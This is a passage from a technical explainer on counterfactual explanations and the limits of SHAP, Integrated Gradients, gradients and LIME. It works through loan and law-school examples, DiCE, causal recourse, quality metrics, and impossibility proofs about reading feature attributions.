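Wachter and colleagues show the same sensitivity in a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. For a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, they asked what would raise a below-average prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the answer changed the grade average to 5.3, the LSAT score to 28.9 and the race to white. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the LSAT score rose to 33.5 and the race again changed to white.

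### What a reader learns from one counterfactual

The applicant learns from the second loan counterfactual that the lender would approve a form with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $30,000. If the lender also reveals the scores, she learns how much the output changes. Both the decision and the size of the change in output apply only to that one change to the form.

She would learn more if she knew that no counterfactual was nearer. With MADs of $20,000 and $5,000, she could then conclude that a raise of less than $20,000 is not enough by itself, since its distance would be below 1. But she would need to know the distance measure, and a search from random starting points can miss the nearest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues mention methods based on logical satisfiability solvers that guarantee closeness.

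A counterfactual does not show whether other changes to the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a lender uses the curve 10x − x² from the previous section and approves scores of at least 24.75. An applicant with x = 6 scores 24, and the nearest approved value is 5.5. She might conclude that lower values are better, but at x = 4 she would score 24 again and still be refused. The lender approves only values from 4.5 to 5.5, and the counterfactual gives just one end of that range. How much a reader can infer about other inputs from a counterfactual depends on what they already know about the model.

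A counterfactual also can't show that an unchanged feature is irrelevant. In the law school example, the MAD-weighted counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, though the same network made both sets of predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision is independent of it.

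### Diverse sets and limits on what can change

One remedy is to give the applicant several counterfactuals. Running the search from different starting points may produce near-duplicates, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a whole set at once. Their method, DiCE, chooses k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ to minimise

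average of loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + λ₁ × average of d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The last term rewards diversity. K is a matrix with the entry 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)) for each pair of counterfactuals, and det is its determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE averages the scaled differences over the features instead of adding them, so the two loan counterfactuals are at distance (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125 and have a diversity of 0.78. Balances of $30,000 and $31,000 with the same salary would have a diversity of only 0.17.

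DiCE also uses a loss that drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold, because pushing a predicted probability to 1 would require larger changes than the applicant needs. After the search, it resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays flipped.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan tested DiCE on neural networks for four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, using 500 inputs from each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were distinct and produced the desired decision, even in sets of ten. On one of the loan datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler searches, but further from the original inputs. The researchers also compared how well LIME and a simple classifier using a few counterfactuals could predict the model's decisions.

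Generating diverse counterfactuals without other constraints can produce useless advice. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a predicted income of at most $50,000, one counterfactual was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. DiCE therefore lets users choose which features may change and set a range for each. A developer checking for bias may prefer to let personal characteristics vary. In the bail data, changing only race flipped one decision, which raises the question of racial bias in the model.

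DiCE needs a model with gradients, which decision trees lack. *Algorithmic Recourse*, by Karimi and colleagues, lists alternatives based on integer programming, genetic algorithms and samples drawn from increasingly large spheres around the input. A review, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), describes CFNOW, which first finds any input for which the model gives a different decision and then improves it. CFNOW also handles images and text by converting them into table-like features.

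### Recourse through a causal model

A list of features that may change still shows only roughly what a person can do. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change, such as race, from features a person can change directly, such as a bank balance. A credit score falls between the two because it can change only as a result of something else, such as higher savings.

They replace the search for a nearby input with a search for a cheap action:

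choose an action A to minimise cost(A), provided that the model approves the features that result from A

Finding those features requires a causal model, with an equation for how each feature depends on the others. In the loan example, balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the applicant's savings. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Use her current features to find U, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
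2. Apply the action, such as a raise to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on salary. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, which is just enough for approval.

As a fraction of each feature's range, the $10,000 raise is about half the size of the $5,000 increase in balance that an ordinary search returns.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual reliably produces the intended features only if the changed features do not affect any others. Otherwise, the action may not change the prediction. For example, moving a rice paddy 100 metres uphill to raise its predicted yield also makes the paddy about 1°C cooler, so the predicted yield may stay the same.

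They also tried the method on German credit data. A model had classed a 32-year-old man seeking a 24-month loan of $1,938 as risky. The ordinary counterfactual changed only his age, to 38. The causal search's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by its equations would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people, following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

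However, Karimi and colleagues had fitted the equations by linear regression, and they used the same equations to find the advice and to test whether it would work. A real applicant who saves less than 30% of her raise would fall short of 225,000, and the lender would refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because they are hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that people also use counterfactuals to check their records for errors. Correcting a wrong salary on a form does not change the applicant's savings, so an ordinary counterfactual suits that purpose.

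### Quality criteria

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by five criteria. In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) measured all five criteria for each of four search methods, using a neural network that approves or refuses credit. The four methods include CARE, which is based on a genetic algorithm, and their own method, GradCFA.

| Criterion | Measure | Wachter and colleagues | DiCE | CARE | GradCFA |
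|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Probability that the model gives the wanted class (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Proximity | Average scaled change per feature (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Sparsity | Share of features that change (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Plausibility | Scaled distance from the nearest real cases (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
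| Diversity | Determinant, as in DiCE (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Only validity concerns whether a counterfactual answers the what-if question correctly. Researchers often measure it as the share of counterfactuals that get the desired decision. Proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity help choose among correct answers, but they conflict. For example, the 2017 search makes the smallest and fewest changes, but its counterfactuals are the least like real cases and the least diverse.

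GradCFA has the best average, but it minimises a weighted sum of the same five quantities, and Sanderson and colleagues chose its settings on the inputs they used for the comparison. A different weighting could favour another method. For example, an applicant who wants the smallest possible change cares little about diversity.

### Five types of counterfactual

A valid counterfactual may stop working if another feature also changes. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally distinguish counterfactuals that can fail this way from those that can't. They start from nine axioms, such as the requirement that a method always return an explanation, and prove which axioms can hold together. The compatible combinations yield five types of counterfactual for models whose features each have a finite number of values.

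| Type | Meaning | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every input that lacks any of these values gets a different decision | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Replacing all these values of the input with any others changes its decision, if the rest stays fixed | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Every input with these values gets a different decision | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Every input with these values gets a different decision, and all the values are new to this input | No |
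| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this input changes its decision, if the rest stays fixed | Yes |

In the loan example, a balance of $30,000 is a credulous sufficient reason. It leads to approval with a salary of $75,000, but not with a salary of $60,000, which lowers the score to 210,000. A balance of $45,000 is a sceptical sufficient reason, because it gives a score of 225,000 even with no salary. The applicant has no necessary reason for her refusal, since small changes to either or both features leave her below the threshold.

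Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including every method that picks the nearest input by a distance measure, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These reasons describe the effect of one exact change. A reader who expects another feature to change too, such as their salary next year, needs a sceptical reason, which holds whatever values the other features take. No method can always supply one, because sometimes none exists. For example, suppose a model approves an input when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, so it refuses (0, 0). Changing either feature alone leads to approval, but changing both leads to refusal, so neither change guarantees approval if the other feature might also change.

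Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and cover many changes at once. They base this claim on earlier cognitive science research and did not test it with readers.

### Counting changes, and testing features one at a time

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) scores each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals in a set that change it. With the two loan counterfactuals, salary and balance each get 0.5. With only the nearest one, balance gets 1 and salary gets 0, although a raise could also have secured the loan.

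The frequency therefore measures how often the search changed a feature to flip the decision. It doesn't show the direction or size of the change, or whether changing that feature alone could have flipped the decision. A diversity term in the search also raises the scores of features that a plain search would have left unchanged.

The same work introduces two scores that test a feature more directly, by controlling what the search may change:

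necessity of feature j = share of requested counterfactuals found when only j may change

sufficiency of feature j = share found when every feature may change − share found when j must stay fixed

Suppose we request one counterfactual for the loan applicant. Changing either her salary or her balance alone can flip the decision, so each has a necessity of 1. Holding either one fixed does not prevent approval, so each has a sufficiency of 0. Now suppose her salary can't rise above $95,000. Raising salary alone gives a score of only 220,000, which is too low for approval, so the necessity of salary is 0. Holding the balance fixed blocks approval, so the sufficiency of balance is 1.

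"Necessity" here means that some permitted change to the feature flips the decision. This is much weaker than a sceptical necessary reason in Amgoud and Cooper's classification, which requires every change to flip it. An applicant can use the two scores to judge whether changing a feature alone could be enough and whether they could succeed without changing it. But neither score gives the value the feature would need, and a failed search does not prove that no counterfactual exists. On one loan dataset, the 2017 search often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals, which raised the measured sufficiency of some features.

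Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found that the top-ranked features of LIME and SHAP often scored low on both necessity and sufficiency. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) treat these two properties as the basis of all successful explanations and give an algorithm that finds explanatory factors relative to a chosen context. For credit refusals, researchers have proposed responsiveness scores, which measure how often changing one feature would secure approval.

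### SHAP with counterfactuals as the baseline

Another approach keeps SHAP's formula but changes the baseline it compares the applicant with. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) argue that SHAP is a weak guide to changing decisions because its baseline is arbitrary and it doesn't show which direction to change each feature. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, uses a set of counterfactuals for the applicant as the baseline.

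The table shows the loan applicant's earlier SHAP scores, which use the average applicant as the baseline, and the scores from the same linear-model formula with counterfactuals as baselines.

| Baseline | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant ($90,000 and $20,000) | −15,000 | +25,000 |
| Both counterfactuals | −12,500 | −12,500 |
| Only the nearest counterfactual ($75,000 and $30,000) | 0 | −25,000 |

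Her balance looks like a strength compared with the average applicant's, but it accounts for half of the 25,000-point gap between her and approved versions of herself. Counterfactual SHAP thus measures how much each feature contributes to the gap between her score and the scores of these particular approved inputs.

When a single counterfactual changes one feature, the attribution also gives the exact effect of that change, for any model. An attribution of −25,000 means that the applicant's score would rise by 25,000 if her balance rose to $30,000. When a counterfactual changes several features that interact, the attribution is again an average over different orders of change. When there are several counterfactuals, it averages over alternatives that the applicant would not normally combine. A reader needs to see the counterfactuals themselves, because an attribution of −12,500 does not show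 what balance to aim for.

### When the counts and the Shapley values agree

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that scoring features by how often counterfactuals change them can give the same scores as Counterfactual SHAP after two adjustments. The first gives each of a counterfactual's c changed features a credit of 1/c. The second applies SHAP to the model's decision, coded as 0 or 1, instead of its numerical output.

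The scores then agree if every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing any one or more of its changes restores the original decision. When we switch a counterfactual's changed features back to the applicant's values one at a time, the first switch restores the original decision, so the first feature gets all the credit and the others get none. Each of the c changed features comes first in 1/c of the possible orders, so each gets a score of 1/c.

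Without maximal sparsity, the adjusted frequencies and the Shapley values can differ. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's salary to $100,000 and her balance to $30,000, and also changes her phone number, which the model ignores. The adjusted frequency is 1/3 for each feature, but the Shapley values are 1/2 for salary, 1/2 for balance and 0 for the phone number. Frequencies therefore can't distinguish features the model uses from features the search changed for another reason, such as making the counterfactual look realistic.

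Whether the counterfactuals are maximally sparse affects the scores in practice. Albini, Sharma and colleagues explained 1,000 predictions on each of three datasets, using the 100 nearest real cases with a different decision as counterfactuals. They then made these counterfactuals maximally sparse and recalculated the scores. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was between 0.43 and 0.84 for the SHAP-based methods, but as low as 0.03 for the frequencies.

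When the condition holds and there is one counterfactual, a nonzero score for a feature means that the decision would revert if the applicant made every change except the one to that feature. The score does not measure the size of that change or the effect of making it alone.

### Shorter lists and scores from the search path

*Refining Counterfactual Explanations with Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley towards Actionable Minimality* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) presents COLA, which uses Shapley values to decide which of a counterfactual's changes to keep. COLA runs any counterfactual search and matches the original inputs to the resulting counterfactuals. It then computes SHAP scores with the matched counterfactuals as the baseline. The user sets a limit C on the number of changes. COLA picks C changes at random, favouring features with large positive or negative scores, and copies those features'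 counterfactual values into the original inputs.

For the counterfactual with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,000, each feature has a score of −25,000. If C is 1, COLA would keep one of the two changes, and either would bring the applicant to exactly 225,000. COLA can also treat a group of inputs together. In an example from You and colleagues, a shop wants four visitors to register. One plan gets two of them to register by changing four spending and click values, and another gets the same result by changing two.

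COLA thus addresses whether a smaller joint change would do nearly as well. To match inputs and counterfactuals, You and colleagues recommend optimal transport, which finds the pairing that requires the least total change. They prove that if the model's output can't change faster than a fixed rate, this pairing gives the tightest version of their bound on the gap between the current and wanted outputs. But the bound doesn't guarantee that a shortened list of changes still works, so the user must run the model with those changes applied to find out.

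GradCFA also returns feature scores together with its counterfactuals, but takes them from the search itself. At each step, it records the gradient of the model's output at the current candidate. The score of a feature is the size of its average gradient over all the steps, without a sign:

GradCFA score of feature j = |average of ∂f/∂xⱼ over the steps of the search|

The search starts from random values rather than the applicant's own, so the score may not describe the model's behavior near her values. On the curve with a threshold of 24.75, a search that moves evenly from 8 down to 5.5 passes through slopes from −6 to −1, and one that moves evenly from 2 up to 4.5 passes through slopes from 6 to 1. Both give a score of 3.5, while the slope at the applicant's value of 6 is −2. The score therefore measures how strongly the output responded to a feature along the search path, not what would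 happen if the applicant raised or lowered that feature. Only the accompanying counterfactual can be used to answer a what-if question about her application.

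## Proofs that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can mislead about input changes

A positive SHAP score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, though it is easy to read it that way. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a simple counterexample in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The model returns 2 − (x − 1)². Its only feature, x, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and therefore a SHAP score of +2. An output of 2 is the highest the model can give, and increasing x to 2 would lower it to 1. Knowing that her x is above average could mislead her further, because it seems to confirm that higher values help.

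SHAP scores can also hide which feature has the larger effect. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. As long as any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the last feature to become known changes it. Each of the d features comes last equally often, so each gets a score of f(x)/d. If the model has two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and both score 0.5. Raising the first by 1 would bring the output to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 would bring it to 11.

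Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for many what-if questions, no way of reading the scores, however careful, avoids these mistakes.

### The what-if question as a hypothesis test

Their theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about how a model behaves near an input x, such as whether the output rises with income. The reader sees the feature scores and applies some rule to them. The rule can be as complicated as the reader likes, and it may involve chance, such as "answer yes with probability 0.7 if the score is positive". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by two numbers:

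- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule answers yes, among all models for which yes is correct.
- Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule answers no, among all models for which no is correct.

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule for reading its scores,

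sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The rule can therefore do no better than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as it does when the question concerns a small raise and the baseline is the whole population of applicants. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near x does not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not.

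### How the proof works

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. For such a model, every complete and linear method gives that feature a score of f(x) minus the average output on the baseline, and gives all other features zero. The proof keeps the model fixed near x and changes it elsewhere until that feature's score takes any desired value.

The earlier curve, 10x − x², can serve as an example. At x = 6 the output is 24, and with the reference values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 the SHAP score is +10.7. Suppose we want to know what happens between 5 and 7. We can redraw the curve there without touching its value at any reference point:

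| Model | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 | x = 7 | x = 8 | SHAP score at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | +10.7 |
| Rising between 5 and 7 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 16 | +10.7 |
| Flat between 5 and 7 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 16 | +10.7 |

All three models also return 0 at x = 0, 16 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 10. Raising x from 6 to 7 lowers the first model's output, raises the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. A reader who saw only the score, the output and the average output could not tell the models apart. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 doesn't distinguish them either, because it gives +24 for all three.

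We can produce any score at x = 6, not just +10.7, whether the model rises, falls or stays flat near 6. For a score of c, the average output over the six reference values must be 24 − c. Only one of those values, 6 itself, lies between 5 and 7, so we can make the outputs at the other five average 24 − 1.2c without changing the model between 5 and 7. For a score of −100, they must average 144.

The proof of the bound takes one model for which yes is correct and one for which no is correct, and modifies both to have the same scores without changing the correct answers. The rule receives the same scores in both cases, so it returns yes with the same probability p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

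The failure comes from comparing the model's output with its outputs at distant inputs, when the question is about nearby ones. Interactions between features can't be the cause, since these models use only one feature. The theorem no longer applies when the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. With 7 as the only reference value, the score for the original curve is 24 − 21 = 3, which is how much the output would fall if x rose to 7.

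The bound is the same for every complete and linear method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), a critique of the axioms behind these methods, also proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

Conditional SHAP is not linear, so the theorem does not cover it. But when features are independent, it gives the same scores as the interventional version, and those scores are also misleading for the three models in the table. Kumar and colleagues describe another weakness that arises when features are dependent. For the earlier model, which returns 1 only if two independent yes-or-no features are both 1, each feature scores −0.125 at (0, 0). Adding a third column that always copies the second feature shrinks the first feature's score to −0.083, although changing the first feature has the same effect as before.

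### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, in which an applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve her output. The direction that helps is opposite in the first two models in the table, so she can't learn it from a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score.

The other task is finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A developer wants to know whether changing the feature near this input affects the output. The feature has the same large score in all three models, although small changes to it affect the output of the other two models but not the flat one. Conversely, if the other five outputs average 24, the score is zero even if the model's output rises or falls steeply between 5 and 7. A developer who takes a score near zero to mean that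 the watermark has no effect could therefore approve a model that depends on it.

Gradients escape the theorem because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for them when the changes are small enough.

### What the theorem means for one trained model

Sensitivity and specificity here are worst cases over a class of models, so two models with the same scores and different correct answers are enough to bring their sum down to 1. The theorem would hold even if ordinary training almost never produced such a pair. It therefore doesn't give the probability that a SHAP score misleads about a developer's particular credit model.

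The scores alone therefore cannot justify an answer about which way the output would move. Anyone who infers a direction from them also relies on a belief about the model, which may be sound. If the model is linear, dividing a score by the feature's distance from its mean gives the feature's weight. Or an applicant may know only that the output depends on one feature and never changes direction as that feature increases. If her value is above every reference value and her score is positive, the output must rise with the feature. But an applicant who knows that the lender has forced the output to rise with income does not need a score to know the direction.

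Comparing scores for several inputs can also help. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the difference between a feature's SHAP scores at 7 and at 6 is exactly the effect of changing that feature from 6 to 7, because the baseline average cancels. However, computing the score at 7 requires running the model at 7, and comparing that output with the output at 6 already gives the effect.

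Bends like those in the proof can be built into practical models. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues deliberately built models that discriminate illegally on realistic applicants but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. Experiments are needed to show how often ordinary training has a similar effect, and Bilodeau and colleagues also ran some.

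They also prove a result about typical cases. Over a simple family of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear method's score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. A quadratic example of our own shows how such a figure can arise. Let the model be ax + bx², the baseline have mean 0 and variance 1, and the input be x = 1. The score is then a, but the slope is a + 2b. If a and b come independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, then 2b is larger in magnitude than a at least half the time. In those cases the slope has the sign of b, which matches the sign of a only half the time. The score's sign is therefore wrong at least a quarter of the time, and about 35% of the time if the distribution is normal.

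This kind of result is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it depends on the family of models, and trained models are not random polynomials. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof also assumes that the baseline's mean is zero without listing this as a condition, so the figure of a quarter may not hold for other baselines.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to run the model on randomly changed inputs, as in the test from the first section, and answer yes if any run reveals a change. In their example, this takes about five runs for one feature and about 20,000 for ten features together.

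This works because there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, a feature varies over a range 5% wide, and the output rises by more than 1% somewhere in that range. The feature must move by at least 1% for the output to reach this peak, and by at least another 1% for the output to come back down. The peak therefore takes up at least 2% out of 5%, or 40% of the range, and a random run misses it with probability at most 0.6. With ten features, the peak may take up only 0.4¹⁰ of the possible combinations, or about one in 10,000, so the test needs many more runs.

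These numbers hold only if the peak is not at the edge of the range. When the output rises steadily with a feature, the largest change is always at the edge, so half of the guaranteed width falls outside the range. A random run could then miss with probability 0.8, and detecting the change 90% of the time would take 11 runs instead of five. With one feature, also running the model at both ends of the range solves this. But with ten features and the peak in a corner, the guaranteed share falls to 0.2¹⁰, and random sampling could need more than 20 million runs.

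A developer with a question about one feature can therefore run the test instead of computing an attribution, and the test takes little compute. Testing joint changes to many features takes a lot of compute, though the theorem gives no reason to think that SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores would do better.

### A separate argument from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on different grounds, comparing the scores with the features a decision logically depends on. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if keeping their current values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features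 whose values can be changed to flip the decision.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example of a model with three binary features. The model returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0, so it returns 0 for the input (1, 0, 1). The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this output, so x₃ is irrelevant, but its SHAP score is 0.125.

An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), one model returns 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), it returns 0.

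| Feature | SHAP score | Output if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.12 | 1 |
| x₂ | −0.12 | 1 |
| x₃ | −0.12 | 1 |
| x₄ | +0.17 | 0 |

Changing any of the first three features flips the decision, but changing x₄ does not, even though x₄ has the highest score. It scores highest because the model can return 1 only if x₄ is 1, so learning that x₄ is 1 while the other features are unknown doubles the expected output, from 0.1875 to 0.375. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that models with this defect exist for any number of features from four up.

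To find out how common such cases are, they had earlier examined all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features, assuming all inputs are equally likely. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on at least one input. For 12%, a relevant feature scored zero on at least one input. These percentages make the problem look more frequent than it is, because a function is counted if it fails on just one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature ranked too high in at most a tenth of the roughly one million combinations of function and input.

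Trained models had the same problem. In decision trees for six public datasets, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset. These datasets are small logic puzzles with six to ten features, so the rates may be quite different for credit or medical data. Huang and Marques-Silva calculated all these values exactly. The SHAP software approximates them, and its ranking matched the exact one for only 3.5% of the 3,200 inputs.

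Many models' outputs change gradually, unlike those of functions of yes-or-no features, which jump abruptly. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

The more serious difficulty is that an "irrelevant" feature, though never needed to flip the decision, can still undo a flip. In the three-feature example, changing x₁ to 0 makes the model return x₃, so the output becomes 1. Changing x₃ to 0 as well brings the output back to 0. A nonzero score for an irrelevant feature is therefore misleading for someone who wants to change one feature, but less clearly so for someone who might change several.

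Another example avoids this dispute because SHAP gives a score of zero to the only feature that changes the output when changed alone. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. It returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it returns 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), changing x₁ alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x₂ alone has no effect. Yet SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. The two contributions to x₁'s score cancel because learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output by 0.25.

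### Repairs that change the game

In game theory, a game is a rule that assigns a value to each set of players, and Shapley's formula divides the total value among the players. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that SHAP is right to use Shapley's formula but applies it to the wrong game. They keep the averaging over orders but replace SHAP's v(S), which is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

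One of their replacements uses the logical definition directly:

v(S) = 1 if keeping the features in S at their current values guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise

For numerical outputs, the user can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. In the two-feature example, x₁ guarantees the output and x₂ does not, so the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the four-feature example, the first three features get 1/3 each and x₄ gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) presents an implementation of scores based on this game.

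A corrected score of zero guarantees that changing the feature alone cannot change the output by more than the tolerance, which a SHAP score of zero does not. A nonzero score means only that the feature belongs to some minimal combination of changes that would alter the output. It doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. The refused loan applicant from the first section would get 0.5 for salary and 0.5 for balance, because only the two together guarantee refusal. If salary and balance have no upper limit, every other refused applicant would get the same scores, however close she was to the threshold. For any model that depends on only one feature, that feature gets a corrected score of 1 whether the output rises or falls near x.

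The correction is also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva note that for one family of logical circuits, exact SHAP scores are quick to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. Computing scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also reveal which features are relevant, so it cannot be done quickly unless P = NP.

A milder repair needs only a small change to the SHAP software. It still averages over unknown features but replaces each output with 1 if it matches the current output and 0 if it does not. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. But if the model's outputs are already 0 and 1, recoding them can only reverse the signs of the scores. In the four-feature example, x₄ would still have the largest absolute score, so Létoffé and colleagues present the change as removing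 only some of the known problems.

### Whether SHAP answers a different question

Defenders of SHAP can reply that all these results test it on a task it was not designed for. Kumar and colleagues describe this reading, in which the scores explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average. People tend to ask for explanations in this contrastive form. On this view, the person at the peak of Kumar and colleagues' curve has a score of +2 because her output is 2 above average, and the score was not meant as advice.

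That is a fair reply to the theorem, but it works less well when features interact. In the two-feature example, the output is 1 and the average is 0.75. The output is always 1 when x₁ is 1, so knowing x₁ is enough to account for the gap of 0.25. Yet SHAP credits the whole gap to x₂. The arithmetic is correct, but few people who asked why the output was above average would accept x₂ as the reason.

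Kumar and colleagues raise two further doubts. First, the model may never produce the average output, as when it returns only 0 or 1 and the average is 0.25. It is then unclear why anyone would have expected that output. Second, people are selective about contrasts and prefer certain causes, such as one without which the outcome would not have happened, whereas SHAP averages over every order in which the features could become known.

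Using one real person as the baseline removes the doubt about the average and changes the question to "Why did I get this output when she got that one?" The scores then have one what-if reading that holds for every model, even with interactions, which is that their sum is exactly how much the output would fall if every feature took the other person's value at once. A refused applicant who compares herself with an approved one therefore learns the effect of submitting that person's entire form, but not the effect of copying only part of it.

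## Proofs that limit gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations

The impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients depends on completeness, so it does not cover gradients, linear fits to nearby outputs such as LIME, or counterfactual explanations. These explanations usually describe the model close to the applicant, and most what-if questions are also about that region. But a model can match any of these explanations exactly and still behave unexpectedly a short distance away. Several proofs show when this can happen and what extra information would prevent it.

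### How small a change has to be

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a change is small enough, the gradient detects whether the output is sensitive to it. For any single differentiable model, this follows from the definition of a slope. If the slope is 4, a small enough increase in the input raises the output by about four times that increase.

The difficulty is which one chooses first, the size of the change or the model. A reader normally has a change in mind before she sees any gradient. For example, she might ask whether changing x by up to 1 could move the output by more than 1. The three models below all return 24 at x = 6 (sines are in radians).

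| Model | Slope at x = 6 | Largest change in output between 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 + 4(x − 6) | 4 | 4 |
| 24 + 0.01 × sin(400(x − 6)) | 4 | 0.01 |
| 24 − 4(x − 6) + 0.01 × sin(400(x − 6)) | 0 | About 4 |

The second model is flat apart from a steep ripple only 0.01 high. It has the same output and slope at 6 as the first model, but the correct answer to her question is the opposite. The argument used against SHAP therefore also applies here, and the sensitivity and specificity of any rule she uses to read the slope add up to at most 1. Choosing a smaller change in advance doesn't help, because a model can always have a narrower ripple.

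In the text that Bilodeau and colleagues updated in January 2024 for publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the proposition still fixes the size of the change before the model is chosen, but the proof chooses that size using one particular model's derivative. The ripple therefore seems to defeat the proposition as worded. The proof supports a weaker statement, that every model has some size of change below which its gradient is a good guide. For the rippled flat model, an increase of 0.001 raises the output by 0.0039, close to the 0.004 that the slope predicts. But the gradient alone isn't enough to work out how small a change must be for the gradient to be a good guide.

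Even the weaker statement has no counterpart for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because shrinking the neighbourhood only leaves more of the baseline outside it.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation rules out any model behaviour that the prediction alone does not. This is more general than testing one way of reading an explanation.

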